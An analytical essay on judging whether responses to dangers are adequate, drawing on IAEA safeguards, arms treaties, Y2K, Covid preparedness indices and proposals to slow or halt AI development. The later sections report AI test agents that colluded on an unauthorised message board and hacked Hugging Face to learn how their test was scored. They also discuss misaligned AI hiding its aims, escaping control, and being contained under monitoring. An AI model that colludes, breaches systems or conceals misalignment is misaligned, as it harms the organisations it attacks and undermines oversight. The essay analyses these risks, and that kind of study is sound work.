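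Nuclear weapons require rare, measurable materials, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can set numerical standards for its inspections (known as *safeguards*). A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The *conversion time* is how long it takes to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, and the *detection time* is how long inspectors may take to notice that material is missing. The quantities and conversion times in the table come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition.

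| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium oxide | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals are meant to ensure that a theft is detected before the material can be made into a bomb, but those in the first two rows allow too much time for that. A government that had everything else ready could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, and inspectors who noticed almost three weeks after that would still have met their goal. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that an advisory group proposed the original values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections,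 not as requirements. Anyone who uses such standards to judge adequacy should check them against the danger they are meant to prevent.

The agency also sets a *detection probability*, the chance that its checks reveal a theft that has occurred. In the 2001 glossary, "high" means 90% and "low" means 20%. Repeated inspections can make up for a low detection probability. If material stays missing and each inspection independently has a 20% chance of revealing it, ten inspections have an 89% chance. But ten monthly inspections take ten months, and the bomb may exist by then. A 20% chance of exposure may still deter a government that has much to lose. The IAEA, however, calls the deterrent effect "essentially non-quantifiable" and says that safeguards cannot give absolute assurance.

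Verification can also miss activities that governments don't declare. Until the early 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared sites. They then discovered undeclared nuclear work in some countries that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 1997 the agency adopted a model for additional agreements that give inspectors more information and access.

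In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and 137 of them also had an additional protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, or 41% of the 182. In another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material. Many of the remaining states have little or no nuclear industry, so the 41% understates how much of the danger the agency can check.

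For AI, the nearest counterpart to plutonium is the specialised chips used in training, which some proposals would track. Experts have not agreed on an equivalent of the 8-kilogram figure.

### How long agreements last

Compliance can also end because a government leaves the agreement. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was in force from February 2011 to February 2026, the longest period its terms allowed. But inspections took place in only the first nine of those fifteen years. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

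The Iran nuclear deal was much shorter-lived. Its limits took effect in January 2016. Verification worked, and the IAEA repeatedly found Iran in compliance, but a new American president withdrew the United States in May 2018, after 28 months. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. American officials had estimated that, under the deal, Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. By 2024 their estimate was one or two weeks.

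If an agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 35% chance of lasting a decade. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, its annual chance of collapse has to be about 1%. Anyone who relies on a ten-year agreement should therefore explain what would keep it in force through several changes of government.

### Whether the response arrives in time

A society has to notice a danger, decide what to do, put the decision into effect and then complete the protective work, such as building defences or doing safety research. An invented example gives each stage a duration.

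| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Detect the danger | 6 |
| Decide on a response | 12 |
| Implement it | 12 |
| Do the protective work | 24 |
| Total needed | 54 |
| Time until the danger | 36 |
| Shortfall | 18 |

If developers agree to a six-month delay, the time available rises to 42 months and the shortfall falls by a third, so the protection arrives 12 months late.

Starting the work earlier is an alternative to a longer delay. If researchers begin as soon as someone detects the danger, while politicians deliberate, everything is finished after 30 months. That saves 24 months, four times as much as the delay. It works only if researchers can make progress without the money, authority or access that the decision would give them.

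The 36-month figure is a best guess, but a response has to reach its target with the required confidence. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the danger arrives within 18 months, a response must be finished within about 18 months to have a 90% chance of being in time. By that standard, even the faster plan would finish a year late.

The example's invented durations may also be too short. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply two years later, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even the earlier date is 80 months after the proposal, compared with the 24 months the example allows for deciding and implementing.

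The danger may arrive sooner than expected. DT Next reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If the whole field sped up that much, progress that would have taken 36 months at the old pace would take 18. A timetable that was adequate a year ago may therefore be too slow now, even if every deadline is met.

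### The Collingridge dilemma

The drawback of starting early is that people don't yet know what harm a technology will do. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but by the time they know its harms, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. A city in 1900, for example, could have planned its streets to limit cars, but few people foresaw the traffic and pollution. By the time the harm was clear, millions of people lived where they couldn't manage without a car.

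Acting earlier shortens implementation because there is less to undo, but it increases the risk of choosing the wrong measure because the evidence is weaker. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions flexible so that people can easily correct mistakes when they discover them.

The dilemma does not always hold. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, more than a decade before the Montreal Protocol. Industry already used CFCs widely by then, yet it replaced them fairly quickly once substitutes were available.

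Agreeing in advance what to do at each level of danger saves time. It also eases the dilemma, because the strict measures take effect only if the evidence appears. Amodei's proposal, as DT Next describes it, includes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a rule still fails if the tests miss the dangerous capability, or if the government raises the threshold rather than enforce it.

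### The response as it is or as it will become

A response that is inadequate today may become adequate as people learn about the danger. In late 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett criticised what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. He thought many stories about AI catastrophe relied on governments failing to notice the danger or doing little about it.

Events that year had given Barnett reasons for doubt. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had announced a summit, Congress had held hearings, and prominent scientists had signed a statement that AI could cause extinction. Barnett stressed that all this happened while AI was still relatively harmless. He expected governments to tighten their rules as AI improved, because capabilities would grow visibly over years and because people plan ahead, often listen to experts, and naturally don't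 want to be killed.

Barnett estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a simulated environment or examine its internal workings for hidden motives. He didn't claim that these rules would be enough. He allowed that the problem might be too hard for ordinary regulation, and he worried more about badly designed rules than about having none.

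Barnett also inferred that governments would probably act without further pressure from people worried about AI risk. His evidence for this was weaker, because he cited the extinction statement and an open letter calling for a pause as signs of society's reaction, and organisations devoted to reducing such risks had arranged both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in October 2017 that society would never get a clear signal to act. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it.

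Yudkowsky concludes that smoke is evidence of a fire, but an alarm also lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so people can leave without looking foolish. He expects no such alarm for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, because any sign short of AGI itself will be open to dispute. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how soon it will come. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it.

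A reader's comment on the essay shows why waiting for certainty may be futile. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If the danger had a 1-in-20 chance of arriving each month, a 54-month response would have only about a 6% chance of finishing in time, and waiting would give no sign that the danger was near.

Yudkowsky suggests that people who would rather act later should have a schedule of what to do and how long before AGI to start it. Without one, he argues, they are probably just procrastinating.

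Other readers thought an alarm might be possible. One pointed out that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so society might train itself to react to a chosen sign. Another thought that an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl could change public attitudes. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* separates these ideas into "fire alarms", which are signs that people agree mean AGI is near, and "warning shots", which are events such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory.

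### What governments did from 2023 to 2026

A warning came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

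In 2023 Barnett had discussed a very similar scenario from the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which an AI hacks a large computing cluster and people forget the news as quickly as they forget an oil spill. The philosopher Stefan Schubert had called this reaction implausible, and Barnett agreed. They were right that such an event would hold attention. OpenAI asked for mandatory national regulation in September, a US senator opened an inquiry into the break-in, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said the industry needed to "pace the frontier".

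Attention has produced fewer binding rules than Barnett's argument suggests. The table compares four government measures by what they cover, what makes people comply, and when they apply.

| Measure | Coverage | Compliance | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models in the US | Mandatory reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering AI in the EU | Legal duties with fines | In force since August 2024, with some duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
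| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Voluntary, with outside auditors | Signed eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The two leading countries | No limits to comply with | Next exchange due by November 2026 |

The executive order central to Barnett's case lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it. The accord came quickly, but the government cannot enforce its measures in court. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists these measures as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so the accord leaves out every Chinese developer.

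The U.S. dialogue with China could eventually improve coverage. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help detect dangers sooner, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down or test anything.

At the end of November, Amodei was still proposing that American law require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations and place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Barnett's forecast has eight years left to run and may yet prove correct, but the record undermines his expectation that rules would steadily become stricter as AI improved. The US government dropped mandatory reporting while AI advanced rapidly, and its main measure after a serious incident was voluntary.

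Yudkowsky's predictions also have a mixed record. He expected the heads of major AI laboratories to dismiss fears of catastrophe until the end. Amodei and Altman no longer do so, if they ever did, so either the end is still far off or this prediction was wrong. His main claim has held up better. Even after the Hugging Face attack, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while Altman, who had seen the same warning signs, disagreed.

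Both views therefore support giving two verdicts, one on the measures in force and one that includes measures likely to follow. Future measures should count only with an estimate of how likely they are and when they would take effect. Suppose present measures leave a risk of 8%, and stricter rules would cut it to 0.8%, within a target of 1%. If the rules have a 60% chance of arriving in time, the response is inadequate now and has a 60% chance of becoming adequate. If the target must be met with 90% confidence, both verdicts are "inadequate".

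At 90%, the top of Barnett's range, the response would just pass. But his range is for the chance that rules with sensible requirements arrive before 2035. If the danger may come in 2029, the chance that matters is that rules strong enough to reach the target arrive before then, and it must be lower than his estimate.

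## Checking the method against past outcomes: the millennium bug and Covid-19

The absence of a disaster in a past case is weak evidence that the response was adequate, because disasters are rare even when precautions are poor. Suppose an analyst thinks a response is equally likely to have left a 0.1% risk of disaster, which would be adequate, or a 10% risk, which would not. If no disaster follows, she should raise her confidence that the response was adequate from 50% to only about 53%, because the chance of avoiding disaster was 99.9% in the first case and 90% in the second. She would have learned far more from a disaster, which is a hundred times more likely if the response was inadequate.

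People often infer more from an outcome than it supports. When precautions work, the danger can look imaginary afterwards. Many people call this the *prevention paradox*, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the term to describe how a measure that saves many lives across a population may do little for each person who takes part. People also mistake luck for good judgement. In the 1980s the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this *outcome bias* by asking students to rate a decision to perform a risky heart operation. The students rated it more highly if they read that the patient had survived, even though the risks known beforehand were the same.

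### The millennium bug

From the 1960s, programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits. A program that calculates with such dates goes wrong when the century ends, because it treats 00 as earlier than 99. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) mentions an insurer that sent out renewals running from 1996 to 1900. Software errors were nothing new, but this one could affect a vast number of systems at once, perhaps including *embedded systems*, the small computers built into lifts, power stations and medical equipment.

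American government and business spent about $100 billion on the millennium bug, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Estimates of worldwide spending run up to $500 billion.

On 1 January 2000 hundreds of things went wrong, nearly all of them minor. Eight hundred slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film that appeared to be a century overdue. A botched repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the worst case Thomas describes, which took longer to emerge, a program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's dates of birth. As a result, more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. The error was discovered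 when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

Even the record of failures is unreliable. The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported some there. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, including Spain, but the committee's list mentions only trouble with non-critical computers at two Spanish plants. The committee couldn't check its own reports first-hand.

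### Was the money wasted?

If the target was to avoid serious disruption, the response clearly reached it. People still disagree about whether a much cheaper response would have done the same. The economist John Quiggin thinks it would have, and in *The Y2K scare* (2005) he points to Italy, whose official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to evacuate most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Nothing serious happened in these countries. Small businesses and schools that had done little also reported few problems. Quiggin would have repaired in advance only the critical systems that had to run without interruption, and fixed most of the others if they failed.

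The computer scientist Ross Anderson reported similar evidence before the date in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson 1999), which describes a survey of Cambridge University. The university has a hundred or more departments and roughly thirty colleges, whose activities range from treating patients to running particle accelerators. None of the faults found would have had a serious effect if ignored until January. Anderson thought the departments had, if anything, exaggerated their problems, since one had asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room.

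Quiggin also explains why organisations might overspend. Managers who recommended waiting saved the company some money but risked blame and lawsuits if anything broke, while those who repaired everything ran little risk, because if nothing broke, it would look like proof that the repairs had worked.

Defenders of the spending reply that countries like Italy also made repairs. In 1996 repairs cost one or two dollars per line of code, but automated tools later cut this to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations. Countries that started late also knew which devices to check, and manufacturers had already corrected many of their products. The centre used telephone lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had, and estimated that in 1999 the United States spent 195 dollars per telephone line and Italy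 spent 97. On these figures, Italy's experience shows what happens when a country spends about half as much as the United States, rather than nothing.

But the comparison leaves out everything spent before 1999, when the Americans were already hard at work. The firm that supplied the centre's figures put total American spending at 134 billion dollars, or nearly 780 dollars per line. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, the true ratio was closer to eight to one. Bulgaria, at 2 dollars per line, came even closer to doing nothing, and the only Bulgarian fault on the Senate committee's list is an outage of internet servers. Sweden spent the most per line of the 50 countries compared, which weakens Quiggin's description of the scare as confined to English-speaking countries.

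The best evidence that the repairs were needed comes from tests. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. In 1998 a Swedish power company did the same with a reactor's computers, which shut the reactor down. These tests showed what the unrepaired systems would have done, but we don't know how typical they were, and Thomas, who had run a large consultancy's Y2K business, naturally picked striking examples.

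Thomas and the Senate committee also argue that companies quietly repaired many faults after the date. This explains why so few faults are on record, but it supports Quiggin's argument at least as much as theirs. In surveys before the date, over 70% of American companies reported Y2K faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. A company that can fix a fault before its customers notice could often have waited for the fault to appear.

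The case for the spending is therefore stronger for reactors and payment networks than for small firms. It also weakened over time. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 suggested that only 0.001% would. Much of the checking turned out to be unnecessary, but people could learn that only by testing many chips.

### What would settle it

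The most direct evidence would come from turning the clocks forward on a random sample of unrepaired systems and recording how many failed, how much damage each failure did and how long each repair took. The food company Kraft did part of this when it tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and around three of those had a fault. Suppose each test cost 1,000 dollars. Kraft would then have spent 832,000 dollars, or about 277,000 dollars for each fault it found. The testing would have been worthwhile only if waiting for the faults to appear would have cost more than that per fault. An explosion would cost far more, though a ruined batch of food might cost less.

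Records of identical equipment in different countries would also help. Anderson noticed that British companies were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing, and he concluded that they couldn't both be right. Korea then had some faults, including a heating failure that affected about 900 families, but no severe disruption. Before concluding that this was because the bug was harmless, we would need to know how much of the Korean equipment had received a manufacturer's fix.

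Nobody seems to have collected such data. Australia's programme cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the official review was 17 pages long and did not analyse costs and benefits. In *Y2K*, an essay for the twenty-fifth anniversary, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

### The best-prepared countries

In October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. It used 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100. The questions covered each country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its compliance with international norms and its general vulnerability. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. A year later, both had some of the highest Covid death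 rates among rich countries.

Researchers soon checked whether this was a coincidence. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compares Covid-19 deaths per million up to July 2020 with the index and with a similar assessment coordinated by the World Health Organization. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.37, so countries with better scores tended to report slightly more deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) bases its conclusion on the members of the OECD, most of which are rich. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most published tests of the index against the pandemic found that it failed.

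These studies relied on reported deaths, and countries that are better at detecting a disease record more of the deaths from it. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one records 90% of the deaths and the other 30%, the better-prepared country will appear to have three times the death rate. Rich countries also have older populations, and Covid was far deadlier for the old.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for both problems in turn, holding national income constant. The table shows how the death rate 300 days after a country's first reported case changed with each additional 10% on the index. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

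| Deaths counted | Ratio | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

After both corrections, an additional 10% on the index was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, and with 16% fewer at 100 days. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) also found that higher scores were associated with fewer deaths when they used estimates of excess deaths and adjusted for age.

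The result also depended on when the index was checked. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Someone who judged the index in the first summer would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who judged it a year later. The virus may have reached the best-connected countries first, before good hospitals and laboratories could make much difference.

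The corrected results are more believable than the early ones because the direction of the errors was predictable, but they are still open to doubt. Researchers made the corrections after the index had apparently failed, and a determined analyst can usually find some adjustment that makes a favourite measure appear to work. The correction for missing deaths is also largest where records are worst. At 300 days, the range of uncertainty still reaches 1.00, the value at which a higher score goes with no fewer deaths.

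### Having a capacity and using it

Even if preparedness did save lives on average, the American and British results need explaining. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* treats the index as a measure of baseline capacity, not of what governments did once the pandemic began. In February 2020 many American laboratories could have made their own Covid tests, but federal rules kept most laboratories from using tests of their own until the end of the month. Because the official test kits were also faulty, the country hardly used its testing capacity for several crucial weeks.

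A hypothetical country that can trace the contacts of 10,000 cases a day but uses only a fifth of that capacity traces the contacts of 2,000. A poorer country that can trace 4,000 and uses nine-tenths of its capacity traces 3,600. An index of capacities would wrongly rank the first country above the second.

Even ranking first would not have meant that a country was adequately prepared, just as being the tallest of Sen's mountains doesn't mean that a mountain reaches a required height. According to the index itself, no country was fully prepared.

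### Thirty quiet years

When a technology has run for decades without a disaster, people often take that as proof of safety. If the annual risk is $p$, the chance of $n$ quiet years is $(1-p)^n$. The highest risk still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical *rule of three*, the annual risk could still be as high as about 10% after 30 years without a disaster. A society would need about 30,000 years without a disaster, under unchanged conditions, to show from the record alone that the annual risk is below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public.

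Combining the records of many sites helps less than it seems to. A hundred plants that run safely for 30 years give 3,000 plant-years, enough to show that the annual risk at each is below about 0.1%. But if the risk at each plant were 0.1%, there would still be almost a 10% chance of a disaster somewhere every year. A clean record is even weaker evidence about a disaster that would kill everyone, because nobody would survive to observe any other record.

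Quiggin argued that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs, because a consultancy had predicted that 35% of Y2K failures would happen during 1999 and no critical system failed that year. By the same rule, if failures were independent, seeing none in 1999 was compatible with an expected number of up to three that year, and so up to five or six in 2000. That many failures would not have ended civilisation, but they could have been serious in the wrong places.

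### Better tests than the outcome

Because the outcome alone shows so little about whether a response was adequate, whoever judges the response should write down beforehand what they expect and how confident they are. In July 1998 Anderson told Cambridge's departments there was a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of lesser disruption, a 60% chance of damage through business failures abroad and a 20% chance of no measurable harm to the economy. The last possibility came closest to what happened. A sceptic who had given it 90% would deserve four and a half times as much credit for predicting it.

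The prediction must also be one that people with rival views disagree about. From September 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center correctly forecast few serious disruptions, if any. But people who thought the repairs had worked and people who thought the bug was harmless both expected little disruption in Britain. They disagreed about places that had made no repairs, so forecasts for those places would have been a better test.

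A government can create such places on purpose. It could have chosen some low-risk offices at random, left their computers alone and counted the faults in January. This would have cost little, and would have given a far better comparison than Italy. For a danger that could kill many people, leaving some of them unprotected is usually out of the question, and then near misses are the best substitute. If a plant has had six near misses in 30 years, and engineers think the last safeguard fails one time in twenty, the annual risk of disaster is about

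$$\frac{6}{30} \times \frac{1}{20} = 1\%$$

The clean record alone could show only that the risk was below about 10%. The estimate is too low if staff hide near misses, as many did with Y2K. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to admit their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Protecting people who report faults therefore makes the estimate more accurate.

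Finally, an assessment of preparedness should score how a society uses its capacity as well as how much it has. Inspectors can ask how many tests laboratories processed in the first week of the last outbreak, or run an unannounced outbreak drill and time the response. In December 1999, American officials rehearsed with the system that would collect reports of Y2K failures and ran into problems a few weeks before they needed the system.

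## Competing models of a sufficient response to advanced AI

Any judgment of the response to AI depends almost entirely on a model of what would suffice, because nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. Forecasters who worried about the millennium bug, by contrast, could compare their predictions with what happened in Italy and Korea. The models for AI differ widely. Some people want to stop progress for decades, some want better testing, and others think AI needs much the same protections as any powerful technology.

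Some models are also worked out in more detail than others. Larsen (2026), who led the Plan A project, writes in *Plan A* that many other proposals exist but nobody has publicly played out any of them as a scenario in nearly as much depth. An abstract proposal can hide difficulties that a detailed one would expose, so critics can find the most to attack in the most detailed model.

### A verified slowdown

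*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out Plan A, attributes the danger to a race between AI companies. Larsen and his five co-authors expect the companies to build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. They don't expect the leading company to be far ahead or to slow down for safety, and they don't expect people to keep control of superintelligent AIs built in such a hurry. Even if the companies did align their AIs, a tiny group, possibly one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take over. Plan A has to prevent both the loss of human control and a takeover by such a group.

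The Planned Obsolescence post *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, so neither would have to fear that the other was cutting corners to get ahead. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, gives the main phases.

| Period | What happens in the scenario |
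|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their large data centres and pause new training, while people go on using existing models. Most other countries join. |
| 2030–2035 | Research resumes under common rules. Companies train more capable AIs step by step, up to the level of the best human experts. |
| 2035–2040 | Capabilities stay at that level while people and AIs work on alignment. |
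| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, AIs take over important functions from people, and work towards superintelligence resumes. |

According to the AI Futures Project's launch post, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The ten extra years are meant to satisfy the first of four principles, to buy time. The second is to publish almost all AI research, so that outsiders can see how companies train their models and what values they put into them. The third is to spread AI widely. Kokotajlo, interviewed in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), thinks this would follow from the first two, because other companies and countries would catch up if the leaders slowed down and published their methods.

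The fourth principle, reversibility, deals with a problem that the first three create. While the deal lasts, the world keeps building computers. If the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and go much faster than it would have in 2030. Plan A would therefore have the parties destroy the data centres built since the deal. In Hamamoto's account, the scenario makes this credible by having China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build some of its own in Mongolia, so that each side's computers are within the other's reach.

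### Why a decade

Kokotajlo thinks a few months of extra safety work would probably be too few. An AI that is clever enough to know it is misaligned may hide this until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on finding and fixing each fault as it appears. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart a training run with a different design. Four interruptions of nine months each would add up to three years. Safety measures can also slow training itself.

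He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research themselves. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking at a hundred times human speed, could finish in a few years. The plan depends mostly on this assumption, because people would have to get honest alignment research from AIs whose own alignment they have only partly established. Until people can trust these AIs, the plan relies on containing them in closely monitored data centres.

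Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons for not waiting much longer than a decade or two.

1. The deal may collapse, as arms control agreements often have.
2. One country may hide some of its chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
3. Chips and methods keep improving. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, nobody can check whether a rival is doing so.
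4. Other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, keep adding up during the delay.

The first three are reasons to think a deal has a limited life. But Rodriguez and Cox also report that Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. If the research needed twenty-five years and the deal could last only fifteen, governments would have to choose between launching an AI they didn't trust and waiting for the race to resume. In the scenario, alignment succeeds in time, so governments don't face this choice.

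### Objections to Plan A

Semafor writes that Plan A reads "a bit like a fairy tale", in which leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. The AI Futures Project largely concedes that the plan is unlikely, since it presents Plan A as a recommendation. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group puts the odds of something like the plan happening at 5–20%, while Hamamoto reports a range of 3–15% across five of the authors. Kokotajlo has since made the first step less demanding. He now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies, which would also slow the Chinese developers who build on their work, and then invite China to do the same.

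A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post raised a different political problem. The reader thinks that if a president believed superintelligence was close, the government would be more likely to take over the private AI companies than to leave it in their hands, since a takeover is simpler to explain to voters and has legal precedents. Plan A relies on many competing companies to keep power dispersed, so a government takeover could concentrate power, one of the two routes to harm, even if the deal with China held.

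Economists have criticized the scenario's growth figures. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute seriously doubts that an economy could grow by 50% in one year, as America's does in the scenario's 2032. He may well be right, but the deal could still prevent a takeover if growth were 5%. Lower growth would make the deal harder to keep in force, though, because public support in the scenario is paid for with a share of the growth.

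Publishing research is risky because if someone discovers a much more efficient way to train AI, everyone learns of it, including anyone who has hidden chips. The group responds that companies would have less reason to look for such methods if they couldn't keep them secret, and that the parties would get most of their progress from bigger computers, which they can switch off. Inspections also depend on human judgement. If a data centre uses 2% more electricity than declared, an official has to decide whether this is an accounting error or a hidden project, and may be under pressure to avoid a crisis.

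Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Lifland's estimate of a misaligned takeover under the plan, as Hamamoto reports it, is 28%. Both are far above HSE's upper limit of about 1% over a century. Plan A is therefore inadequate by any of the regulators' targets, even on its proponents' estimates, and the group's subtitle describes it only as the least bad plan they know of. It could still count as adequate under one of Jones's limits of 26.5% to 29%, which apply if AI greatly lengthens people's lives. Kokotajlo's figure is well below that range, and Lifland's falls within it.

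### A halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an international agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which would probably take well over a decade. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI.

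MIRI's researchers assume that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would probably escape control and cause human extinction. On that model, better testing can't make up for not knowing how to build a safe system. They accept that halting advanced AI development would have serious downsides. The world would forgo useful AI, America would give up its lead, inspectors might learn sensitive secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also want governments to build the ability to halt development before deciding whether to use it, partly because the same monitoring would help against terrorism.

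The AI Futures Project uses the name "Plan S" for an indefinite halt. Hamamoto reports that the group is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A. Plan S is simpler, so non-expert regulators have fewer chances to get it wrong. In the group's sketch, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

The group still prefers Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would also have less advanced AI to study during the halt, so they would have learned less by the time the race resumed. Some supporters of a halt would dismantle the factories that make advanced chips so nobody could restart the race quickly. But that would make a hidden cluster of chips more valuable to its owner, because no one else could match it.

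The choice between a slowdown and a halt depends on how long the deal would last. Suppose a hypothetical slowdown needs 11 years and then leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a halt needs 25 years and then leaves 2%. If the deal collapses before the required period ends, the risk is 60% under either option. The table gives the total risk.

| Chance that the deal collapses each year | Slowdown | Halt |
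|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 15% |
| 2% | 24% | 25% |
| 5% | 34% | 44% |

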